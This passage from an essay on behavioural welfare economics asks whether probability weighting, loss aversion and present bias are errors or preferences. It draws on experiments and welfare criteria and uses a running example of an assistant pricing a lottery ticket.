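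The doubtful decisions had a flatter weighting curve, meaning that prices responded less to changes in the odds. When people reported no doubt, the median decision showed essentially no probability weighting. Enke and Graeber's explanation is similar to the one in models of noisy perception. They suppose that people who can't work out a lottery's value move towards some middling answer. When Enke and Graeber made the problems harder, for example by writing the probabilities as sums or adding a second stage to the lottery, people reported more doubt and the curve flattened further.

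On this evidence, an assistant might ask the ticket buyer how sure they are of the 13 dollars and give that price less weight if they hesitate. Bernheim and colleagues tested whether low confidence can justify that. They asked people to rate their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. When the rating was below 50, people took the sure amount 43% of the time, compared with 78% when it was higher. The common ratio effect also reversed among the less confident choices. An analyst who discarded those choices would conclude that people want to be cautious and that a lack of caution is a mistake.

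Random guessing could explain part of this result, because in this experiment someone who guessed would take the sure amount half the time and appear risk neutral. But guessing is unlikely to explain all of it. In the lottery problems, less confident people changed their choices more when the sure amount changed by two dollars, whereas guessing would have made their choices depend less on that amount.

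The difference from Enke and Graeber's findings may come partly from the tasks. Someone who is unsure could name a middling price in one experiment, and so overvalue long shots, but split evenly between two options in the other, and so look indifferent to risk.

### What do people mean by "not sure"?

Bernheim and colleagues asked another 600 people why they had been less than fully confident. The researchers offered eight possible reasons and explained each with a story about a man choosing between two social events. Four of the reasons, such as misunderstanding the options or relying on a shortcut, suggest that the person thinks they may have chosen badly. The other four, such as finding the options almost equally good, do not.

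In choices between lotteries, reasons that suggest a poor decision got people's highest rating only 22% of the time, while other reasons got it 87% of the time (the figures overlap because of ties). The most common top reason, in half of the cases, was that people couldn't know what the chosen option would pay. People who had taken the gamble gave this reason about twice as often as those who had taken the sure amount, which would explain why confidence goes with caution. In mirror tasks, reasons that suggest a poor decision came top 52% of the time, and confident people were more often right.

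The researchers then repeated the survey with 349 people, using a question from Enke and Graeber's later work, which asks how certain people are that an option is their best decision given their preferences and information. Although 97% passed a check of whether they understood the question on their first attempt, not knowing what they would get was still the top reason in 45% of cases.

Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*, replied that this reason is ambiguous. People who gave it might have meant only that the payoff was unknown, or that not knowing the payoff made it hard to tell which option they preferred. They repeated the survey with 206 people and added a question asking which meaning people intended. In 74% of the responses that put the unknown payoff first, people chose the second meaning.

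Independent evidence supports the reply. In the choice data of Peterson and colleagues, people contradicted themselves more often when a gamble's possible payoffs were further apart, which suggests that risk does make choosing harder. The follow-up question is weaker evidence because it offered only two answers, one a fuller version of the other, and some people may have picked the fuller answer because it sounded more thoughtful.

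Even if Enke and Graeber are right about what people meant, finding a choice difficult doesn't show that someone chose badly. Enke and Graeber agree, and say that nobody to their knowledge had proposed cognitive uncertainty as a general way to detect mistakes. They acknowledge that some of their earlier work was imprecise on this point. They still consider hyperbolic discounting over money a mistake, but they base this on low confidence together with inconsistent answers, mirror tasks and experiments that made the problem harder.

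Enke and Graeber also describe two people who are unsure about a gamble. One knows exactly how much they dislike risk but can't work out which option suits that attitude. The other isn't certain how much they dislike risk but makes the best possible choice given that doubt. The first person's decision could clearly be improved. Enke and Graeber doubt that the second person's could, because a planner with only the same information would make the same choice.

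Bernheim and colleagues define improvability differently, by assuming a planner who fully knows the person's values. That planner could improve the second decision if there is a fact about the person's attitude to risk that the person hasn't discovered. If the ticket buyer has no settled attitude to long shots, there may be no such fact. A confidence test therefore assumes that people have definite values and can sense when their choices don't match those values. Even then, an assistant that learns of the buyer's doubt needs a better price than 13 dollars.

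### What if people can see that there is no risk?

Mirror tasks assume less about values than the other tests, because they require only that people prefer more money to less. In the main experiment, a third of the participants filled in their tables after making all their choices. Their mirror choices closely resembled their lottery choices. They took the "safe" bag too often, but less often when both amounts were scaled down. Bernheim and colleagues then tried several ways to make the absence of risk clearer.

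| Condition | Safe choices, lotteries | Safe choices, mirrors | Common ratio effect, lotteries | Common ratio effect, mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables after all choices | 76% | 64% | 17 points | 14 points |
| Table before each choice | 74% | 55% | 15 points | 6 points |
| Reminder that mirrors have no risk | 77% | 56% | 14 points | 8 points |
| Format close to Oprea's | 78% | 60% | 14 points | 4 points |
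| The same format with a reminder | 76% | 53% | 10 points | 2 points |

The columns for safe choices cover problems with unshrunk amounts, where an unbiased person would choose the safe bag half the time. Clearer presentation brought the mirror choices close to that level but hardly changed how often people took the sure amount in lotteries. If the same mistake had caused both patterns, clearer presentation should have weakened both.

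The tables people filled in before each choice give more direct evidence. In 12% of mirror tasks, people wrote down different payoffs for different colours, as if the bag were a lottery. They then took the "safe" bag 71% of the time, compared with 53% when they recognized that there was no risk.

Carelessness doesn't explain this difference well. In the format close to Oprea's, people who made no errors on the comprehension questions chose the safe bag 49% of the time in mirrors but 81% in lotteries. They were slightly more cautious with lotteries than people who made errors. Oprea, by contrast, found that people who made more errors departed further from the average payout.

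Bernheim and colleagues considered six explanations for the matching patterns. Three of them would mean that people could make better lottery choices: people misunderstand both tasks in the same way, take the same shortcuts in both, or make the same arithmetic mistakes in both. The evidence was against all three. For example, 82% of people in one experiment said they had done calculations in the mirrors, but only 48% said so for the lotteries. The researchers also found that people who miscalculated would have shown almost no bias towards the safe bag if they had followed their own wrong answers.

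The other three explanations don't cast doubt on the lottery choices. People may mistake a mirror for a lottery. This explanation had the most support. They may knowingly use their feelings about lotteries to avoid calculating. Or they may distrust their own calculations and prefer an amount they can read. In an experiment with 375 people, when the second option was worth more, participants chose it 93% of the time if only the first option needed a calculation, and 84% of the time if only the second did.

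The results weaken the argument that caution over small stakes must be a mistake, but they don't show that it is a preference. Even with Oprea's format and the reminder, people chose the smaller payment in 27% of mirror tasks, so they still made many errors of other kinds, some of which may also affect lottery choices. The experiments also measured caution and the common ratio effect in choices between two options. The ticket buyer overpays for a small chance of a large prize, which researchers usually observe when they ask people to price lotteries. Evidence that caution persists when options are presented more clearly therefore doesn't weaken the argument that a γ of 0.61 estimated from prices reflects error.

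### Would people change their minds?

In 1952 Allais gave his problems to the statistician Leonard Savage, who chose the common answers and so violated independence, an axiom of his own theory. Savage reconsidered, changed one answer and concluded that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original answers were reasonable. A natural way to settle the dispute is to test whether other people also change their answers after hearing the arguments.

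Slovic and Tversky tested the effect of reflection in 1974 with 29 people. Each person answered Allais's problems, read an argument for the side they had not taken, and answered again. Violating Savage's axiom remained the most common response. The sample was very small and the choices were hypothetical, but a later experiment with 147 people and real money had a similar result. Of the 60 people who first violated the axiom, 32 complied after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who first complied, 33 violated it after reading Allais's. Because almost equal numbers switched in each direction, the share of people who violated the axiom stayed at about 41%.

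In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people about general rules, or axioms, before showing them any particular problem. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, saw six axioms as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. For each axiom, they could let the rule make a choice for them or choose for themselves. About 85% accepted a typical axiom. Only about 10% accepted rules that said the opposite, so people weren't just agreeing with whatever the experimenters offered.

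Participants then chose between lotteries. Those who had accepted an axiom violated it about as often as those who had not. The experimenters showed participants each conflict between their choices and an axiom they had accepted, and let them change their choices, drop the axiom, do both or change nothing. They changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, dropped the axiom in 13% and kept the conflict in 37%. For independence, the axiom closest to the Allais dispute, they changed their choices in only 34% of cases and dropped the axiom in 16%.

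When someone revises a choice to fit a rule, Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the original choice as a mistake. They assume that the later decision better reflects what the person wants, because the person now sees both the rule and what it implies. This assumption is reasonable for an axiom such as dominance, which says to prefer a lottery that gives a better chance of every good result. Participants accepted dominance more often than any other axiom, and most of those who accepted it then violated it, so many of them probably hadn't noticed that one lottery was better.

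The way the independence axiom is explained may influence people's answers. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts teaching people abstract axioms with confronting them about their choices. A diagram of coloured circles doesn't show people that accepting independence means giving no special value to a guaranteed million dollars. An argument about the actual choice does, but it may persuade them because someone in authority wrote it. In an online version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people with lower scores on a test of reflection were more likely to change their choices to fit the axiom. They may have had more errors to correct or been more willing to defer.

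Mongin (2019) proposes giving more weight to the judgements of people whose earlier answers identified them as rational. If some of them endorse a rule after reflection, that supports the rule in a way that ordinary choices cannot. This would reduce the influence of confused participants, but the analyst first needs a standard for deciding who is rational. If that standard includes independence, it will exclude everyone who agrees with Allais.

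An experimenter could give the ticket buyer a similar chance to reflect by pointing out that the buyer would refuse a bundle of 100 such tickets at the same price per ticket. Some buyers would then stop buying single tickets, while others would say they enjoy the separate draws and keep buying.

Treating these answers as final assumes that what people conclude on reflection should override what they want at the counter. That assumption is more plausible when reflection reveals something the buyer had overlooked than when the buyer already knew everything relevant and was in a different mood. Someone who agrees on Sunday that the tickets are a waste of money may buy another on Monday with the same facts in mind, and the assistant then has to choose between two sincere answers.

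## Can people's actual experience show whether a choice was a mistake?

If a buyer sincerely gives one answer on Sunday and a different one on Monday, an assistant could look for evidence outside the buyer's opinions by finding out how the tickets make the buyer feel. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) proposed a general standard of this kind. Decision utility, which hybrid models estimate, is the value a person's choices give to an option. Experienced utility is how good or bad an outcome feels while the person lives through it.

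Their first example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He never remembers the shock, so he doesn't care which toaster he uses. A model that predicted his choices perfectly would give the toasters equal value, but his gasp at each shock shows that they are not equally good for him.

Kahneman and the economist Richard Thaler developed the idea in a 2006 article, *Utility Maximization and Experienced Utility*. They treated the claim that people choose what they will enjoy most as testable, and described situations in which it tends to fail, such as when people shop for next week's food while hungry or rely on a distorted memory of an earlier experience.

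### Adding up moments

Most outcomes last longer than a moment, so the test needs a way to combine feelings over time. Let u(t) be how good or bad the person feels at time t, with 0 for a neutral feeling. Kahneman and colleagues set three conditions for the total:

- Adding a neutral period to an experience leaves its total unchanged.
- Making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an experience with a better part improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it.

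They prove that, given a technical assumption about continuity, these conditions hold exactly when the total ranks experiences by

∫ v(u(t)) dt

where v never decreases and v(0) = 0. The function v is necessary because a rating of 10 may not mean five times as much pleasure as a rating of 2. Suppose the buyer feels hope at level 2 for five hours and elation at level 10 for one hour. If v(u) = u, the two contribute 10 each, but if v(u) = u², hope contributes 20 and elation 100. If equal steps on the scale mean equal differences in feeling, v can be a straight line and the ratings simply add up. Otherwise, someone has to judge which whole experiences are better before anyone can work out v, and the buyer's choices can't supply that judgement because they are what the test is meant to check.

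The total also ignores the order and dates of the moments. Kahneman and colleagues argue for this time neutrality, but no record of people's feelings could show that it is correct. They also assume that a person uses the rating scale in the same way throughout.

The third condition may look doubtful, because a strenuous walk is more welcome after a morning at a computer than after a morning of tennis. Their answer is that the earlier activity changes how the walk feels, so the ratings already include its effect. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, still finds philosophical problems with this condition and with time neutrality. For example, someone might want their life to go from worse to better, and not just for the pleasure of noticing the improvement. *Back to Kahneman*, a 2024 critique, argues that researchers may struggle to find experiences that they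 can measure completely and that are independent of a person's other experiences.

### When people choose more pain

A cold-water experiment provides the clearest case of a gap between decision utility and experienced utility. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 students hold one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed by about one degree but remained unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

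The students seem to have followed the peak-end rule, judging an experience by the average of its worst and final moments. The 21 students whose pain fell noticeably in the last 30 seconds of the long trial rated it, on average, 8.5 out of 14 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. If 8.5 was also the peak, the short trial scores 8.5 and the long one (8.5 + 4.4)/2 = 6.45, so under the rule these students would remember the long trial as less painful. Of the 21, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the 11 whose pain hardly fell.

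This is strong evidence of a mistake because it requires few assumptions. The first two conditions alone imply that an extra period of pain can't improve an experience, whatever v is and whether or not dates matter. The students didn't say they wanted more pain, and people who compare written records of two such trials almost always prefer the shorter one. An analyst who saw only the students' choices might conclude that they don't mind how long pain lasts.

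People neglect duration outside the laboratory too. In a 1996 study by the physician Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman, patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. The average of their peak and final pain correlated at 0.67 with their later ratings of the whole procedure. The length of the procedure varied widely but correlated with those ratings at only 0.03.

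Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman then ran a randomized trial with 682 patients (*Memories of colonoscopy*, 2003). For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the tube in place for up to three minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients remembered less discomfort overall (4.4 out of 10, versus 4.9). Over the next five years or so, 53% of them had another colonoscopy, versus 48% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, although it became statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical history, the reason for the examination and what it found.

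If we count only the minutes in the clinic, the longer procedure was worse for the patients. But if remembering it as milder persuades some of them to return for an examination that catches cancer early, the longer procedure may give them a better life overall. Whether it was worse therefore depends on the period over which we add up their feelings.

Later research supports the neglect of duration more clearly than the special importance of peaks and endings. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and people's overall evaluations, while duration had almost no effect. But the average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak-end score. Mah and Bernstein tested the rule on small gifts with 988 people aged 2 to 97. They expected people to be less satisfied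 with a good gift followed by a lesser one than with the good gift alone, but did not find this.

### Do losses hurt as much as people expect?

Researchers have compared loss aversion with feelings more often than any other component of a hybrid model. Someone who requires a gain of 200 dollars to risk losing 100 may be right to do so if losing an amount feels twice as bad as winning it feels good. Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006), in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, tested whether it does.

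In the first study, 54 people either played a guessing game or watched a computer play it. The players started with 5 dollars and ended up either 4 dollars ahead or 4 dollars behind. The watchers predicted that, had they played, losing would have changed their mood more than winning. The players who won were no happier than those who lost. But each group had only about a dozen players, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

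The second study compared each person's predictions with their later feelings. Researchers gave 51 students 5 dollars each and tossed a coin to decide whether each would win another 5 dollars or lose 3. The students expected the loss to affect them more than the larger gain would. Winners felt about as happy as they had predicted, but losers felt better than they had predicted, both immediately and ten minutes later. Before the toss, the losers had mostly expected to think about their disappointment, but afterwards they most often thought about the 2 dollars they still had.

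The students could easily console themselves with the money the experimenter had just given them, and a loss from their own savings might hurt more. Kermer and colleagues accept that the gift made consolation easier, but reply that the students knew about it when they made their predictions and still failed to foresee how much it would help.

Evidence from investors suggests that the error isn't limited to small gifts. *Financial loss aversion illusion* followed a panel of investors from 2008 to 2010, when both gains and losses were frequent. The investors were twice as sensitive to negative returns as to positive ones when they rated returns they expected. This asymmetry shrank by more than half when they rated returns they had experienced. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) report that people's happiness after gains and losses is unrelated to the loss aversion in their choices.

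Other results are more mixed. Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference point theory*, describe some studies in which losses had more impact than gains, some in which they had less, and some in which the two were similar. Part of the problem is choosing where to measure from. If someone's mood is +1 before a gamble, +4 after winning and −3 after losing, the win has the greater effect measured from zero, but the loss has the greater effect measured from the starting mood (4 points versus 3). Kermer and colleagues avoided this problem by subtracting each person's starting mood.

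Researchers also disagree about whether people's choices show loss aversion over small sums. Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, found loss aversion in five samples totalling 17,720 people, though it was weaker in those with more knowledge and experience of the subject. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, reproduced the result with the same tasks, but no longer found loss aversion for small losses after removing differences in how the tasks presented gains and losses, such as the sizes of the amounts. A loss-aversion parameter may therefore partly measure the task, as can happen with weighting curves estimated from price lists.

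If people overestimate how much losses will hurt, an assistant has a reason to lower the loss-aversion parameter, but not necessarily to remove it. Suppose someone turns down a coin toss to win 150 dollars or lose 100 because they count losses double. If losses actually feel 1.3 times as bad as equal gains feel good, the loss should count for only 130, so accepting the toss would make them happier on average. They would still be right to refuse a toss to win 120 or lose 100.

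### How would the lottery ticket feel?

The same method can assess the 10-dollar ticket if we can express feelings in a common unit. Suppose each dollar the buyer spends elsewhere brings one unit of enjoyment. Winning brings elation in addition to the enjoyment the 100 dollars will buy, and losing brings disappointment in addition to the enjoyment the lost 10 dollars would have bought.

Suppose the buyer predicts 40 units of elation and 4 of disappointment but would actually feel 20 and 2. The buyer may also get a week of hope, worth 7 units. The table gives the ticket's average value to the buyer at the true 5% chance of winning.

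| What the assistant counts | Value of the ticket |
|---|---|
| The prize | 5.00 |
| The prize, predicted elation and predicted disappointment | 3.20 |
| The prize, felt elation and felt disappointment | 4.10 |
| The same, with the week of hope | 11.10 |
| The same, but with felt disappointment of 4 instead of 2 | 9.20 |

In this example, the buyer's predictions make the ticket look worse than it is. The buyer overestimates the joy of winning by more than they overestimate the pain of losing, but they lose 19 times as often as they win. Even with both predictions corrected, the ticket is worth 10 dollars only if the week of hope is counted, and two more units of disappointment would be enough to reverse that conclusion.

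An analyst who knew that the ticket was worth 11.10 dollars to the buyer, but didn't know about the feelings, would infer that the buyer gave a 5% chance a weight of about 11%. The buyer's price of 13 dollars is 8 dollars above the average payout. Counting the feelings justifies 6.10 dollars of that difference, and the remaining 1.90 would still look like an error.

Dread could have the opposite effect on near-certainties. If a 95% chance of 100 dollars causes a week of worry as bad as losing 6 dollars, the person should value it at 89 dollars, and the analyst would infer that they underweight high probabilities. So hope and dread together could produce part of the inverted-S curve even if people perceive the odds correctly.

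Under the rules of Kahneman and colleagues (1997), hope and dread count because the ratings must include the effects of anticipation. Some evidence suggests that people care about these feelings. In a 1987 study by the economist George Loewenstein, people said they would pay more for a kiss from a film star of their choice in three days than for an immediate one, and more to avoid an electric shock in a year than to avoid an immediate one. But Loewenstein asked for hypothetical prices and did not measure hope or dread.

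To measure the buyer's hope, an assistant would have to ask about it before the draw. Kahneman and colleagues (1993) suggest that people may leave hope out when they look back on an experience that ended in disappointment. Since 95% of the tickets lose, the buyer's answers to "was it worth it?" after each draw would tend to reflect the disappointment and leave out the hope. The buyer's forecasts may not help much either. According to Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), people are good at predicting whether an event will feel pleasant or unpleasant but much worse at predicting how strongly they will feel. The buyer probably knows that hope is pleasant and losing isn't, but whether buying the ticket was a mistake depends on how strong each feeling is.

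The test also counts hope that depends on misperceiving the odds. Buying the ticket may therefore pass the test for someone to whom 5% feels like 13% and fail it for someone who perceives the odds accurately and feels less hope.

### Is feeling what matters?

People sometimes choose an option that they expect to make them less happy. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones (2012) asked people which of two imagined options would make them happier and which they would choose. For example, one job paid $80,000 and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep, while the other paid $140,000 but left time for only six. People's two answers usually agreed but sometimes differed in systematic ways. Expected effects on their sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and family's happiness helped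 explain their choices, even after the researchers accounted for how happy people expected to be themselves.

These people hadn't overlooked how the options would feel, so a gap between decision utility and experienced utility isn't enough to show they were mistaken. A defender of the test can reply that the choices were hypothetical and that people may mispredict how much status or purpose will matter to them. But a mother who takes a tiring job for her children's sake isn't predicting her own mood, so better data on it wouldn't show she was wrong.

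The philosopher Robert Nozick made the point more generally in 1974 by imagining a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and not only have the experience of doing them. Some of this reluctance may just be a preference for the life they already have. When Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine they had been in such a machine all along, roughly half chose to stay. The rest would leave, however, so many people do seem to value something besides how their lives feel.

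Kahneman and colleagues (1997) anticipated this kind of objection. They apply their theory only where a "separate value judgment" makes experience the relevant standard, and they say this is not true of all outcomes. Few people would dispute that judgment for a hand in cold water, but it is more open to dispute for the ticket. Someone might get little pleasure from tickets but buy them because the proceeds support a local hospital.

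Ratings may also change in meaning over time. Someone who has bought tickets for ten years may still rate their hope at 3 out of 10 because they have forgotten how exciting the first ticket was. Kahneman and colleagues reply that a neutral feeling gives the scale a stable zero, and that people use the scale in similar ways. In the colonoscopy research, for example, an observer's minute-by-minute estimates of pain predicted patients' later evaluations about as well as patients' own ratings did. This is more reassuring about strong pain over half an hour than about the ticket, where the assistant has to compare faint hope over a week with moments of elation after a win, which would come only two or three times a year even for someone who bought a ticket every week.

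### Which components can experience reach?

Records of how people feel can distinguish between decompositions that predict exactly the same choices. Suppose that in one decomposition losses hurt a person twice as much as gains please them, while in another the person only expects this. Researchers can test which is right by measuring how the person feels after gains and losses. This evidence is independent of the person's choices, but using it to identify errors still requires the normative assumption that how the person feels is what counts.

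Given that premise, the test works best for loss aversion and the utility curve, because both describe how much outcomes matter once they happen. If people's enjoyment ratings can be compared, an assistant could check whether a second 100 dollars adds less enjoyment than the first.

Measuring people's feelings can only partly show whether their probability weighting is a mistake. It can show how much of the bend in the weighting function hope and dread explain, but the conditions for adding moments don't determine how to combine outcomes that may or may not happen. The table used the true probabilities, which amounts to assuming expected utility theory for feelings. Someone with Buchak's cautious risk function, r(p) = p², could agree about every feeling in the row worth 11.10 and still value the ticket at only about 5.30, and no measurement of feelings could show that this caution was wrong.

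The test also cannot show that discounting is an error, because it gives every month equal weight and so rules out pure time preference before anyone measures a feeling. It can be used to measure how waiting feels. If a month of impatience reduces the person's enjoyment by more than an extra 20 dollars would add, they are right to take the 100 dollars now, even by this standard.

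## Which extra assumptions separate preference from error, and how much do their verdicts differ?

An assistant that has estimated γ = 0.61 and β = 0.8 needs a rule for turning those numbers into advice. Every such rule adds a premise about what is good for the person, because this can't be inferred from choices alone. Armstrong's structural assumptions are such premises, as is the view that experienced utility is what counts. Economists have proposed others that apply directly to weighting curves and discount rates.

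### Correcting choices towards expected utility

*Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) sets out the method that Wakker still recommends for removing probability weighting. The paper is about health care, where public health services need to know how bad people consider various conditions. To find out, researchers ask people to compare a condition with a gamble between full health and death. The answers depend heavily on how the researchers ask. In a 2005 study by José Luis Pinto-Prades and José María Abellán-Perpiñán, the utility of the same health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80, where death is 0 and full health is 1.

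To correct such answers, the analyst removes loss aversion as well as probability weighting from the fitted model, which leaves expected utility theory. Suppose a patient finds living with a painful condition exactly as good as an operation with a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death. If the patient follows expected utility theory, the condition has a utility of 0.90. If the patient instead gives a 90% chance a weight of 0.71, as someone with γ = 0.61 does, the condition has a utility of only 0.71 (leaving loss aversion aside). Suppose a hospital then offers an operation with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death. Its expected utility is 0.80, so the patient should refuse it if the condition's utility is the uncorrected 0.90, but accept it if the utility is the corrected 0.71. An analyst who uses the corrected figure would therefore recommend the operation,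 although the patient, who gives an 80% chance a weight of about 0.61, would refuse it.

The method assumes that expected utility theory is the right standard and that the fitted utility curve records what the person cares about. It seems to leave people's goals alone and correct only how they pursue them, an appeal that Thoma (2023) examines in *Merely Means Paternalist*. Thoma doubts that the fitted curve measures what the method's supporters intend, and objects that the method imposes risk neutrality on people. Both objections apply even if expected utility theory is the right standard and prospect theory describes people well. In ordinary expected utility theory, the bend of the utility curve can reflect someone's caution. If the curve measures only how good each outcome is, the model has no way to represent caution once the analyst removes the weighting.

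An analyst could instead assume expected utility and fit a utility curve to the choices with no weighting function. Suppose the ticket buyer prices a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of 100 dollars at 13, 29, 42, 57 and 71 dollars, roughly as γ = 0.61 implies. The power curve that best fits these prices is about x^0.77, which makes the 5% ticket worth about 2 dollars. Removing the weighting from a model that includes it makes the ticket worth 5 dollars. Both methods are called expected utility, and under both the assistant would decline the ticket at 10 dollars, but at 4 dollars it would buy only under the second.

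The analyst also has to decide which parameters to remove. Bleichrodt and colleagues keep the bend in the utility curve. In Tversky and Kahneman's theory, one psychological tendency, diminishing sensitivity, bends both the weighting curve and the value curve for gains and losses, so an analyst who removed all its effects would treat everyone as neutral towards modest risks.

### Is there a rational agent inside the person?

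In 2016 the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised methods that recover "true" preferences by subtracting biases. They argued that these methods treat each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts its wishes. There is no psychological reason to believe in such an agent. If people partly construct their preferences as they choose, there may be no true preferences to recover.

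Expected utility theory can't identify the inner agent, because it is a theory of consistency. It can show that a set of choices conflicts, but many consistent rankings lie close to any inconsistent set, and the theory gives no way to tell which is the person's own. Sugden gives the example of a prize that the winner can take as either 100 euros or a coin toss for 250 euros. Someone who thinks of both as gains may like the toss, while someone who thinks of the 100 euros as already won may hate to risk it. Neither view is incorrect. A person who switches between them could reasonably answer that they have no firm preference and see no need to revise either choice.

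The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct preferences without believing in an inner agent. In his view, preferences are evidence of what is good for a person, and some of that evidence is better than the rest. This is a good answer when the person has a fact wrong. If the buyer misread 5% as 50%, the purchase is poor evidence of what they value. It helps less with a buyer who reads the odds correctly and still acts as if 5% were 13%, because someone must first explain why the bent part of the probability weighting curve is worse evidence than the rest.

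Sugden later offered a reading of the Bleichrodt method that does not require people to have true preferences. A planner chooses a model that describes people's choices, a theory of rationality for public decisions, and a function that converts the preferences in the model into ones that satisfy the theory, leaving already consistent preferences unchanged. For the ticket buyer, the function turns (u, γ = 0.61) into (u, γ = 1). Moving γ to 1 is then the planner's own normative decision, not a discovery about the buyer. Sugden allows this because a health service has to justify its decisions to the public in a consistent way, whereas private citizens may take one choice at a time.

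This fits the original paper quite well. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend corrected utilities for cases where a researcher can't discuss people's inconsistent answers with them. They attribute the inconsistencies to the measuring instruments rather than the people, and admit that the existence of true preferences is controversial.

Sugden's reading could apply to a financial adviser whose client has handed over a complex decision and expects a consistent policy, and so to an assistant that manages someone's savings. But it does not support an assistant that talks someone out of a lottery ticket by telling them they have made an error.

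### Trusting only unambiguous choices

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that avoids theories of the mind as far as possible. The analyst starts with a welfare-relevant domain, the set of choices accepted as evidence of what a person values. In this domain, x counts as unambiguously better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. The tests for improvable choices described earlier are meant to help the analyst decide which choices to leave out of the domain.

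*Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Naik and Reck, 2024) restates the rule in terms of frames, which are features of a situation that affect choices but not welfare. If the person ranks x at least as high as y in every frame, x is at least as good for them. The rule works like Pareto dominance with frames in place of people. Under Pareto dominance, a change is an improvement if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

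Suppose the buyer would pay 13 dollars for the ticket at the counter but only 7 after watching 1,000 draws, and both choices are in the domain. The assistant should buy at any price below 7 dollars and decline at any price above 13. At 10 dollars, the rule gives no verdict. It also gives none on the early payment, because the person takes the 100 dollars today but plans to wait for the 120 when both payments are delayed by a year.

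The standard complaint is that the rule gives no verdict in the very cases people dispute. An analyst can get a verdict by excluding some choices from the domain, but the reason for excluding them then determines what the verdict is. If the analyst excludes purchases at the counter, the ticket is worth 7 dollars and the assistant declines it.

Naik and Reck also point out that it may be unclear whether something is a frame at all. Watching the draws might only make the same odds clearer, but it might also use up the suspense the buyer was paying for, which would change what the ticket offers. They add that the rule can go wrong when people overlook options. In an example by Yusufcan Masatlioglu and colleagues, a person never notices y when x is there and so always chooses x. Under the rule, x counts as unambiguously better, even though the person prefers y.

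### The long-run criterion

For present bias, many economists judge welfare by the plan a person would make well in advance, as Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin did in a 2006 paper on taxing unhealthy goods. The analyst sets β to 1, keeps δ and the utility function, and counts the effects of β as mistakes. In the early payment case, with δ = 1, the assistant should wait because 120 dollars is more than 100. The criterion does not apply to the ticket.

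The premise is that preferences should be consistent over time and that the plan made in advance is the consistent one. Critics, including Bernheim, ask why the self who plans while every outcome is still in the future should have authority over the later selves who experience those outcomes. The earlier discussion of reversed plans gave no easy answer to this question.

Naik and Reck justify the long-run criterion without treating β as an error. They give each moment's self equal weight. Today's self values the two payments at 100 and 96. Next month's self values them at 80 and 120, because the 100 dollars would be in the past and the 120 dollars would be immediate. The totals are 180 for the early payment and 216 for the later one, the same ratio as 100 to 120. Each self favours its own moment by the same factor, so the favouritism cancels out and the long-run criterion remains.

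The cancelling requires next month's self to care about money received a month earlier, and nobody can observe a choice about the past. Naik and Reck admit that this idea is philosophically confusing, but they adopt it because otherwise a plan that left all consumption until the last period would count as efficient. If each self cared only about the present and the future, any change to that plan would make the last self worse off. The cancelling also requires β to stay constant through life. If people are present-biased only when young, the planner has to decide how much their younger selves' impatience should count.

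### What an informed person would endorse

Another rule takes a person's preference to be the choice they would stand by after learning the relevant facts and hearing the arguments. An assistant would buy the ticket if the buyer still wanted it knowing that such tickets return half their price on average, and would take the 100 dollars if the person, thinking calmly, approved. The premise is that considered judgement outranks impulse. However, experiments on Allais's problems showed that people's considered judgements depend on which arguments they hear, and that some people keep their conflicting choices even after seeing the conflict.

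When the person is not available to reflect, some economists look at what better-informed people choose. Naik and Reck describe the assumptions behind this approach, known as the counterfactual normative consumer. The better-informed people must be free of the bias, the analyst must be able to observe their choices, and their expertise must be unrelated to their tastes. Benjamin Lockwood and colleagues used the approach in a 2023 study of state-run lotteries. They found that buyers gave the jackpot more weight than expected utility theory allows, and tried to estimate how much of the extra weight was bias.

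The buyer's price exceeds the ticket's average payout by 8 dollars. Suppose people who understand odds well, but otherwise resemble the buyer, would pay 6 dollars for the ticket. Then 1 dollar of the excess looks like taste, and the other 7 look like bias. The weak point is the assumption that these experts share the buyer's tastes. People who find gambling dull may be more inclined to study statistics, or studying statistics may make them find gambling dull. In either case, the experts' price would understate how much an informed version of this buyer would enjoy the ticket.

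### Taking the estimated preferences as the standard

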